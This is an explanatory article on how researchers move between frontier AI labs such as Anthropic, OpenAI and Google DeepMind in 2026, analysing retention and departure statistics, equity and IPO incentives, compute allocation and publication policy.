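# Researchers moving between frontier AI labs, and what it does to competition and safety practice

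## The labs, the people and the kinds of move

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Few people have the experience to do this work, and they change employers often. They join competitors, found companies, and sometimes come back. These moves drew wide attention in 2026, when Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, lost several of its best-known researchers to Anthropic, OpenAI and new ventures while its main model was months late. Investors and journalists treat such moves as a sign of which lab will lead. People who worry about the dangers of AI follow them too, because the staff who test models and write safety policy make the same kinds of move.

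### Which companies count

Three companies are clearly at the front in December 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi reviewed the November releases and put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Zvi put Astra three points behind Fable on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

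Google's place in the leading group is less settled. In August its Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, while its two rivals had released powerful new models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). By the end of November four newer Gemini models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, had helped restore its standing and were competing at the top of industry benchmarks, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. A lab can slip from the leading group and rejoin it within months, so the definition needs the words "at the time".

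It is less clear which other companies count as frontier labs. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI train large models and compete for the same staff, as do Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in China. Shortly after Meta released its Muse Wonder model, Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged it almost certainly no match for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (he thought the same of Google's Argon). By that judgment, Meta is a frontier lab only under a loose definition. Former lab staff have also founded younger companies, such as Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. These hire from the same pool of people, so they matter as destinations whether or not they ever reach the frontier.

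### What the staff do

Labs divide their technical staff roughly by the stages of building a model. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power, or compute. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts well what comes next in vast amounts of text, code and other data. Pre-training staff select the data, decide the network's design, split the calculation across thousands of chips and keep the run going for weeks or months despite hardware failures. Alexander Pritzel, whose planned move from Google to Anthropic is reported in Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*, worked directly on training. Noam Shazeer is best known for architecture, the design of the network. He co-wrote the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, and he later co-led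 Gemini.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product by training it further on chosen examples and on human judgements of its answers. Barret Zoph led post-training for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a study of how today's AI companies came about.

Much coding and agent work also belongs here. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Its trainers have to build the practice tasks and decide what counts as success. Jonas Adler, the other Google researcher in the Outlook Business report, concentrated on coding. Yao Shunyu worked on OpenAI's agent products Operator and Deep Research before Tencent hired him in December 2025, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*.

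Research staff work on projects less tied to the next release. Some look for better architectures, and others study scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and compute. A few apply AI methods to science. John Jumper, for example, led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

Safety staff are employees whose main work is making models safe, testing them for danger or writing the lab's safety policy. The term describes a person's current job, so it may no longer apply, or may newly apply, when they change labs. Arthur Conmy contributed to Gemini 2.5 and to AI coding at Google, and in 2026 he announced he would join Anthropic to work on safety. A count of "safety researchers leaving Google" might include or miss him, depending on whether it uses his old job or his new one.

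People outside model building move too, and headlines tend to group them with researchers. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had hired Google's head of data-centre design. Jasjeet Sekhon left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in November after about eight months as chief strategy officer. He is a statistician who taught at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale and then worked for the hedge fund Bridgewater, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*. His departure may well have hurt Google, but he was a strategist and had not spent years training Gemini.

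### Why so few people have the experience

Most AI experiments are small. A team trains a reduced version of a model, measures it, and uses scaling laws to estimate how a version hundreds of times larger would behave. The estimate can be wrong, since a design that looked better at small scale may lose its advantage at a larger one. Faults that never appear on a hundred chips can also stop a run on ten thousand. People learn to recognise these problems by being there when they happen, but a lab attempts only a few of its largest runs each year, and little of what people learn from them reaches published papers.

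The cost keeps everyone else out. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Zvi quotes, and it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Not all of this goes on training, since running models for customers also takes a great deal of compute, but no university and few companies come close to spending as much.

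Nobody publishes a count of the researchers who have helped train a leading model. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in all roles at the end of September 2026, according to its prospectus, and the number who have done this work must be a good deal smaller. A reasonable guess is a few thousand across all the labs, with a much smaller group who have led such work.

Fletcher and Khan tried to map that smaller group. Their network links about 60 named people in leading roles to around 40 organisations, and OpenAI is the origin or destination of more moves than any other. OpenAI drew heavily on Google Brain, the research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah also moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, then left to help found Anthropic. The map is good evidence that the leaders of these companies come from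 a few workplaces, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because a network that starts from prominent people will almost inevitably look small and closely connected.

Labs are paying the most sought-after researchers for more than technique. These researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Because they attract other scientists, one hire or departure can lead to more. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that frontier labs would do almost anything to recruit leading researchers, a remark that People Matters' *Google DeepMind Nobel winner John Jumper joins Anthropic* repeats.

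Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August 2026, says that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, under human oversight. So far, automating research seems to have made experienced researchers more valuable to the labs. When models do more of the routine work, deciding what they should work on matters more, and Axios found that the companies place extraordinary value on the few people who can direct that work. That could change if the models also become good at choosing experiments.

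### Five kinds of move

Press reports use "defection", "poaching" and "exodus" for quite different events. It helps to separate five.

- Direct hire by a rival: a competing company recruits someone from a lab's staff. Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.
- Spin-out: people who have just left an established company found a new one. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop.
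- Licence-and-hire deal: a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. Google made such a deal in 2024 with Character.AI, the chatbot company that Shazeer had co-founded.
- Return to a former employer: Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz went back to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026.
- Leaving the industry: someone gives up frontier AI work for academia, government, campaigning or something unrelated. The nearest recent case is that of the Google employees who said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon.

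The Pentagon resignations are an imperfect example, because Axios does not report where those employees went, and some may have joined another AI company. Accounts of departures typically leave this out. They probably also undercount people who leave to teach or rest, since those departures produce at most one announcement, while a move to a rival produces one at each company.

One researcher can make several of these kinds of move. Shazeer left Google in 2021 for a spin-out, returned in 2024 through a licence-and-hire deal, and joined OpenAI as a direct hire in June 2026. Returns do not always last, and by June 2026 Zoph was leaving OpenAI for a second time.

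The licence-and-hire deal causes the most confusion. Fletcher and Khan call Google's deal with Character.AI an acquisition. Axios calls it an "acqui-hire", meaning the purchase of a company mainly to get its staff, and puts the price at more than $2 billion. Outlook Business describes an unusual licensing deal at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The last description is the most exact, since Google licensed the technology and hired the leading people, while Character.AI carried on as a separate company. The chipmaker Nvidia's 2026 hiring of the team behind the start-up Essential AI looks similar from outside, though Axios treats it as part of the ordinary consolidation of start-ups.

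Spin-outs do not always cut ties with the lab their founders left. Four of Google's most senior engineers and researchers left to found Discovery Loop, and Google is both an investor in it and its cloud provider, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported at the time. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* presented Dean's departure as something the company was glad to support. By December, Discovery Loop had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

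### A short chronology

Most of the 2026 dates below are when a move became public, and the person can start at the new lab much later. Jumper is subject to a British non-compete clause, which bars him from working for a rival for some time after leaving, and Outlook Business expected him to start at Anthropic only in 2027. Most of the dates up to January 2026 come from Fletcher and Khan.

- 2017–2023: The eight authors of the transformer paper leave Google, among them Noam Shazeer and Ashish Vaswani in late 2021.
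- December 2020 – February 2021: A group of senior OpenAI staff leaves and founds Anthropic.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigns and then joins Anthropic.
- August 2024: Shazeer returns to Google through the Character.AI deal.
- October 2024: Mira Murati, until September OpenAI's chief technology officer, begins to set up Thinking Machines Lab with former colleagues.
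- June 2025: Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, becomes Meta's chief AI officer.
- January 2026: Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz return to OpenAI.
- June 2026: Shazeer announces his move from Google to OpenAI, and Jumper his move to Anthropic.
- August 2026: Demis Hassabis steps aside as head of Google DeepMind; Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le leave to found Discovery Loop.
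- November 2026: Sekhon leaves Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

### What the movement might change

We can't tell from the dates alone whether this movement changes which lab leads or how safely the labs act. Google lost Shazeer and Jumper in June, was months late with its main model in August, and had competitive models again by November. The departures may have caused some of the delay. The delay may also have come first and helped drive people out, or both may have had a common cause inside the company.

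For safety, it is hard to decide what to measure. Fletcher and Khan see a pattern of safety-minded researchers leaving for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded ones stay at OpenAI or return to it. If they are right, the staff who care most about risk are gathering in a few places. That would matter most if it changed safety practice, meaning what a lab does about risk (its testing, staffing, safeguards and release decisions) rather than what it says. A lab can hire well-known safety researchers and still release models on the same schedule, and a lab that loses them may keep the procedures they wrote.

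## Counting who moves where

No frontier lab publishes how many researchers it loses or where they go. The figures in the press come mostly from outside companies that collect public career profiles, chiefly from LinkedIn, and record a move when someone's listed employer changes. These companies use three measures. The retention rate is the share of people hired in a period who still work at the lab after a fixed time, usually two years. The exit rate is the share of a lab's staff who leave in a year. The arrivals-to-departures ratio is the number of people hired in a period divided by the number who left in the same period. A lab can look good on one measure and poor on another, and the arrivals-to-departures ratio depends heavily on how fast the lab is growing.

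### How many new hires stay

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. Its database, Beacon, tracks more than 650 million people, and its retention figures rely on the employment dates that people enter in their own LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire uses Beacon to find start-ups and help them recruit, so its free reports also advertise the firm.

According to the May 2025 report, 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

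Annual exit rates are easier to compare with figures from other companies. If 80% of Anthropic's new hires remain after two years, about 89% stay through each year (0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8), so the exit rate is about 11%. The same calculation gives about 12% for DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI and 20% for Meta. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. That average includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than newcomers, so Anthropic and DeepMind were probably close to normal for the industry, while OpenAI lost people distinctly faster.

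The gap between Anthropic's 80% retention rate and DeepMind's 78% means very little. Both figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so its group of hires was around a hundred people. If two more of them had left, the gap would have closed. OpenAI's rate is harder to put down to chance. The company had 375 employees in February 2023, and its rate was thirteen points below Anthropic's, which is a large difference even between groups this small.

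Meta's 64% retention rate is hardly comparable. LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately, so the figure covers the whole company, including people in sales, moderation and hardware. Meta also cut about 20,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, and the rate does not distinguish resignations from layoffs.

All four figures end in early 2025, before Meta's recruiting drive that summer and well before Google's losses in 2026. Press accounts have also been imprecise about what the figures measure. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, gave the 80% as the rate for employees hired over the last two years, but SignalFire had measured people hired at least two years before. The difference matters because someone hired six months ago has had little time to leave, and a fast-growing lab has many recent hires.

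### Moves between two labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and put the ratio for DeepMind at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It added that some of the DeepMind gap was to be expected because DeepMind's team is larger. That makes sense only if the ratio compares raw numbers of moves rather than each engineer's odds of moving, which is what "more likely" implies.

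Raw numbers are misleading when the labs differ in size. Suppose one lab has 5,000 people and another has 500, and everyone at each has a 1% chance of moving to the other each year. Fifty people would move from the large lab to the small one and five would move the other way, a ratio of 10 to 1, even though people at both labs are equally likely to switch.

The size gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was smaller than that. By Pasricha's figures, OpenAI had 770 employees to Anthropic's 300 towards the end of 2023, about 2.6 times as many. At the start of that year, it had over four times as many. Dividing the 8 to 1 ratio by those multiples makes OpenAI's staff two to three times as likely to go to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to go to OpenAI. That is still a clear preference, but much weaker than the raw ratio suggests.

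The correction for size is less certain for DeepMind because SignalFire gave no headcount. Size alone would produce the 11 to 1 ratio if DeepMind had eleven times as many people as Anthropic. Anthropic had about 300 people in late 2023, so DeepMind would have needed about 3,300, which is believable for a lab that Google had just formed from two research groups. By the end of 2024 Anthropic had just under 1,000 employees, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, so DeepMind would have needed nearly 11,000.

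The size gap has since closed. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy in *OpenAI*, and Anthropic had about 5,300 in September. A new count of moves between them would need almost no correction for size, but SignalFire's June 2026 report included neither that count nor new retention rates for the labs. Journalists still use the old number. When more Google researchers planned to leave for Anthropic in June 2026, Outlook Business cited the 11 to 1 ratio from a year earlier as background.

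### Arrivals and departures

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reports newer figures from the British company Zeki Data, covering a narrower group. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title common at the newer labs. It left out managers, executives, interns and everyone in non-technical work.

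Zeki Data sells information of this kind. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that Zeki's wider database covers around 800,000 people in 115 countries, excluding China. Zeki describes its product as "frontier alpha signals" about individuals, companies and countries. Alpha is the financial term for returns above the market's, so the intended buyers presumably include investors. Investors have more use for news of a reversal than for news of no change, which is a reason to check the dramatic figures with some care.

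In the second quarter of 2023, by Zeki's count, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. Zeki's ratios for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. These ratios mostly measure growth, so they are a poor guide to how much people like working at each lab.

Take a lab that starts the year with N people. Call its exit rate x and its growth rate g. During the year xN people leave. To end the year larger by gN, the lab has to replace those leavers and add gN more, so it hires (g + x)N. Dividing hires by leavers gives

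arrivals ÷ departures = (g + x) ÷ x = 1 + g/x

Zeki also estimated how fast each lab's research and engineering staff has grown since 2022: 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If all three lost 10% of their people each year, the formula would give about 16 to 1 for Anthropic, 11 to 1 for OpenAI and just under 4 to 1 for DeepMind. These differences would come entirely from growth.

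Rearranging the formula gives an exit rate of g ÷ (ratio − 1). The table shows the results beside the exit rates calculated from SignalFire's retention figures.

| Lab | Exit rate from SignalFire's retention figures | Zeki's growth rate, per year | Zeki's ratio | Exit rate from Zeki's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 152% | 22 (2025) | 7% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 21% |
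| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 20% | not reported | 3 (2025) | – |

The two datasets agree fairly well on Anthropic and OpenAI, though they cover different people and years. Anthropic seems to lose people at roughly half OpenAI's rate or less. Antena 3 also reports that Andrew Benson, whose company Hill tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic. This is better evidence that Anthropic keeps its staff than the 22 to 1 ratio is.

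DeepMind's 27% is almost certainly wrong because it combines an average growth rate since 2022 with a ratio of hires to departures from a single quarter, which was only about half over when Zeki compiled its data. A ratio of 2 to 1 means that the exit rate equals the current growth rate. If DeepMind's growth has slowed to 10% a year, its exit rate is also 10%, much the same as SignalFire found for earlier years. The figures for the other two labs have the same problem, but less severely, since Zeki combined growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025.

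Slower growth could even account for the whole fall in the ratio of arrivals to departures from 12 to 2. At a constant exit rate of 10%, a lab has a ratio of 12 to 1 when it grows by 110% a year and 2 to 1 when it grows by 10%. DeepMind's staff probably did not double in 2023 through ordinary hiring, but it merged with Google Brain in the second quarter of that year, when Zeki's comparison begins. Zeki may have counted people as arrivals if they changed "Google" to "Google DeepMind" on their profiles that spring. Nolan does not report whether it did. If so, the starting ratio is too high and the decline looks steeper than it was.

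SignalFire's version of the ratio gives very different numbers. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* (August 2025) reported that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. The order matches Zeki's, but the Anthropic figure is hard to believe. At Zeki's growth rate, it would mean that Anthropic lost the equivalent of 90% of its starting engineers in a year, which contradicts the 80% retention that SignalFire itself had reported. Job titles may explain some of this. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) counted people with standard engineering titles and left out ambiguous ones, so it may have missed many "members of technical staff". It also excluded the new AI labs from its long-term retention comparison because their histories were too short. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention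 rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) made the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI, and named Meta the best performer instead, based on SignalFire's data.

A third estimate for OpenAI falls between the two. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Business Insider analysis, reports that OpenAI has added four engineers for each one it has lost since 2023. It also treats an average tenure of 16 months among OpenAI's American staff as a sign of weak retention. Growth distorts that figure too. A company that quadruples in three years, as OpenAI roughly did, and loses 20% of its staff each year will have an average tenure of about 18 months because most of its people are new.

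Zeki's growth rates also bear on SignalFire's 11 to 1 ratio. The earlier example assumed that a person is as likely to move to a lab of 500 as to one of 5,000. If people who leave instead choose among labs in proportion to the jobs each is filling, size cancels out, and the ratio of moves depends only on how fast each lab hires relative to its own size. With a 10% exit rate, Anthropic hires 162% of its starting staff in a year, DeepMind 37% and OpenAI 107%. That would produce 4.4 moves from DeepMind to Anthropic for every move back, but only 1.5 from OpenAI. On this assumption, growth explains a good part of DeepMind's imbalance with Anthropic and very little of OpenAI's. OpenAI's 8 to 1 ratio is therefore the stronger sign that engineers preferred Anthropic, though the press has paid more attention to DeepMind's.

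### Which people DeepMind lost

Zeki looked at the specialisms of everyone who joined or left DeepMind over twelve months. People who work on large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. Zeki described this as a net loss in that field.

The percentages alone do not show that DeepMind had a net loss of language-model specialists. Suppose it hired two people for each one who left. For every 100 leavers, about 19 of them specialists, there would be 200 joiners, about 31 of them specialists, for a gain of 12. DeepMind would have lost specialists overall only if it hired fewer than about 1.23 people per leaver. The 2 to 1 ratio is well above that threshold, but SignalFire's 2025 figure of 1.17 for engineers across Google is slightly below it, so the answer depends on which ratio is right. DeepMind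 may have gained specialists and still lost experience if the 19 had trained several generations of Gemini and most of the 31 had just finished doctorates.

Zeki's count for AlphaFold needs less inference because it starts from a fixed list of names. Of the 29 authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, and a group that loses 10% of its members each year will have lost about 12 of 29 after five years. The AlphaFold authors have therefore left at close to DeepMind's ordinary rate, although Nolan calls the losses heavy. Meta lost people much faster. By mid-2025, only three of the 14 authors on its 2023 Llama paper were still there, as TechRepublic noted, so nearly half of those remaining left each year. But people usually count a paper's authors after noticing that several have left, so the papers counted are unlikely to be typical.

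Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the remaining 40% elsewhere. These shares may change as more of the leavers list new employers. According to Nolan's 2025 article, DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full pay, so someone who has resigned might not list a new employer for a year.

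Zeki also looked at research and advanced-engineering hiring across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind made 49% of those hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% of them three years later. Zeki named Anthropic and the French company Mistral as the main gainers. A company's share can fall because rivals have arrived, even if it hires as many people as before. Zeki put the growth of research and engineering hiring across the sector at 23% a year. If hiring in this region grew at that pace for three years, DeepMind's own hires there fell by about 30%, compared with a fall of more than 60% in its share.

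### Google's own figures

In July, Google told reporters that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI role accepted. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* includes both statements alongside interviews with current and former employees who described poor morale.

Google's attrition claim and Zeki's falling ratio of hires to departures can both be true. Suppose DeepMind lost 100 people and hired 300 in one period, then lost 90 and hired 180 in the next. Attrition fell, and so did the ratio, from 3 to 1 to 2 to 1. A falling ratio alone doesn't show that more people are leaving, so it doesn't contradict Google's claim.

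Google's statement is hard to check, though. Google gave no number and did not define "AI talent", which could include many people outside DeepMind, such as staff in its cloud and search businesses. The period it covered ended in June, so it missed the founders of Discovery Loop. Researchers who resigned in June but are still on paid non-compete leave may not count as departures yet, depending on how Google keeps its records. Google has the real numbers in its payroll but chose to publish only the direction of change, in reply to a story about low morale. It did not answer Nolan's request for comment on Zeki's findings.

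The acceptance rate is even weaker evidence. Recruiters usually sound people out before making a formal offer, and the rate leaves out anyone who declines at that stage. A lab can therefore have a very high acceptance rate and still fail to hire the people it most wants. SignalFire puts Anthropic's rate at 95%, close to Google's "more than 90%". The rate also doesn't measure whether existing staff stay.

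### What profiles miss

Outside counts depend on people keeping their public profiles current, and prominent people often don't. When two Anthropic engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly joined Meta's new superintelligence group in 2025, neither had updated his profile, according to TechRepublic. Some researchers have no profile at all. These gaps matter little in a company of 100,000, but in a group of a hundred hires, two unrecorded departures inflate the measured retention rate by two points.

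Seniority is harder to measure. Zeki excludes managers and executives, which keeps its group consistent but may drop some of the people who matter most, since a lab's leading researchers often hold management titles. Its data would not include Sekhon's move from Google to Anthropic. None of the datasets records how much each person contributed. A profile lists an employer, a title and dates, so the departure of someone who led a model's training counts as much as that of a recently hired engineer. DeepMind's ratio would still be 2 to 1 if it had replaced each departing Gemini lead with two new graduates.

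## Why researchers move and what holds them back

Counts of moves don't show why researchers move. Neither Noam Shazeer nor John Jumper had publicly explained leaving Google when Kahn (2026) wrote about their departures that June in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*. The best evidence on motives at DeepMind comes from three current and two former employees, who told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Five interviews can show that these motives exist but not how much each one matters, and staff who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues.

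### Pay and pre-IPO equity

Salaries and signing awards are high across the industry. In 2025 Microsoft reportedly hired around two dozen people from DeepMind and offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 plus nearly $2 million in stock on joining (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*). But the largest sums have come from equity in companies that had not yet listed on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO).

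Labs grant equity in two main forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, normally the share's estimated value on the day of the grant, so the holder gains only from any rise above that price. Employees earn both kinds of grant gradually (called vesting), commonly over four years, and those who leave in the first year often get nothing. Anyone who resigns gives up whatever has not yet vested.

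Anthropic's prospectus provides real prices for an example. In 2024 the company granted employees options at an average exercise price of $1.30 a share, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). It listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Dividing the $965 billion valuation from its fundraising earlier that year by the same number of shares gives roughly $55 a share. Suppose an engineer joined in November 2024 and received 100,000 options, which had a face value of $130,000 at the time and vest evenly over four years.

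| Date | Share price | Paper gain on the whole grant | Paper gain on the vested part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, grant | $1.30 | $0 | $0 |
| Mid-2026, $965 billion valuation | about $55 | $5.4 million | $2.0 million |
| November 2026, issue price | $83 | $8.2 million | $4.1 million |
| November 2026, first day's close | about $97 | $9.6 million | $4.8 million |

Employees of an unlisted company usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell their shares. In a tender offer, the company or its investors buy shares from staff at a set price on a set date. OpenAI announced a sale for its employees in June 2026 at $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. The company decides when such a sale happens and who may take part, so employees can hold valuable shares for years without being able to sell them.

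A listing lets employees sell their shares publicly, but most sales are delayed by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed time after an IPO, which keeps insiders from selling too many shares at once. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after it publishes its annual results early in 2027. If the 10% applies to vested options, the engineer in the example could have sold 5,000 shares for a gain of about $480,000 before tax. After the second window, employees must use trading plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They commit in writing to a number of shares, a price and a date, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Companies usually reserve such plans for senior executives.

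The same grant that attracted the engineer now makes it expensive to leave. The unvested half is worth $4.1 million at the issue price, and about $170,000 of it vests with each further month at Anthropic. A rival would have to replace the unvested money before its offer was any improvement. Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion comes to nearly $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Large grants to executives pull up that average (the chief financial officer received 14 million options in 2024), so most people have much less, and the filing does not show how the rest is distributed. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees each hold at least $1 million in vested equity.

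Kahn doubts that money decided the two best-known moves. Shazeer had probably already made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI licensing deal, and Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, thinks he would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. Kahn may be right about both men, but their cases are weak evidence about engineers a few levels below them. Someone earning $2 million a year at Google might reasonably have expected ten times as much from an early grant at Anthropic, and would have been correct.

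### What the listing changes

Anthropic can no longer offer pre-IPO equity. For a $130,000 grant made in December 2026 to grow as the 2024 grant did, the company would have to be worth about $95 trillion. New recruits can still receive very large awards, but these will now be much like Google's or Meta's, which are easy to value, easy to sell once vested, and unlikely to multiply in value. Marcelo Ballve, head of research at Sacra, told Khaleej Times that Anthropic will probably reserve sign-on equity for the most sought-after recruits. Among existing staff, Hill's Andrew Benson said, a junior employee who joined early should do better than a senior one hired just before the IPO.

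The listing also makes it easier for rich employees to leave, though the lock-up has little to do with that. The first releases cover both former and current employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so resigning does not change when a person may sell. Anthropic's seven co-founders are restricted for longer, up to a year, but may transfer up to 29% of their holdings after about six months. Vesting still gives people a reason to stay, but it matters less to someone who already has enough money to start a company, retire or take a university post. The first real chance to see this effect will come in early 2027, once the second selling window has opened.

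A falling share price would also weaken equity's hold on staff. Anthropic closed 17.1% above its issue price on the first day, and the next morning its shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened, on fears of insider selling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Staff with $1.30 options would barely be affected. But people who joined in the autumn of 2026 with shares valued near the issue price could end up with awards worth less than they were promised, which would make them the cheapest for a rival to recruit.

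OpenAI is still private and expects to remain so until at least 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in June that he expected an IPO within the next year, but in September he ruled out 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes him as saying the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. It lost $39 billion in 2025, and The Decoder judged in June that it risked a poor valuation beside Anthropic, whose growth looked stronger. OpenAI can still offer recruits pre-IPO shares, but its current staff depend on tender offers to cash out, while Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares on the Nasdaq.

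Google's parent, Alphabet, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $149 billion at the issue price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Alphabet's shareholders therefore profited from the same rise in value that helped Anthropic hire Google's researchers.

### Access to compute

Researchers need compute to test a new idea at larger and larger scales, and lab leaders divide a limited supply among established projects, customer products and new ideas that may fail. A researcher who loses an allocation may keep their salary, title and team but be unable to find out whether the idea works.

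The best-documented case is Shazeer's. Shortly before he announced his move to OpenAI, Google moved computing power dedicated to one of his projects to a DeepMind team in London, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Outlook Business. Google wanted to improve collaboration between teams and streamline pre-training. At the time, Shazeer was working on a promising new architecture still based on the transformer.

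The timing suggests that the reassignment contributed to his decision, but other explanations fit just as well. A senior researcher's move to a rival can take weeks or months to negotiate, so Shazeer may have decided to leave before the compute moved. Google may also have learned, or guessed, that he was going and stopped funding a project that would soon lose its leader. Shazeer did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. His differences with Google also predate this dispute. He left in 2021 because he was frustrated that it was slow to release a chatbot, and Kahn reports that current and former DeepMind staff still describe it as bureaucratic and risk-averse.

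Few companies have more compute than Google, so if compute did matter, the problem was the share that reached a researcher's project rather than the total. A large company has to divide its compute among more uses, including search, cloud customers and products with billions of users. Smaller labs can promise a researcher a specific share. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they keep such promises, because none of them publishes how it divides compute among research teams.

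### Freedom to publish

Academic researchers build their reputations through papers, and DeepMind long attracted them by letting them publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. According to Nolan's summary of the report, researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

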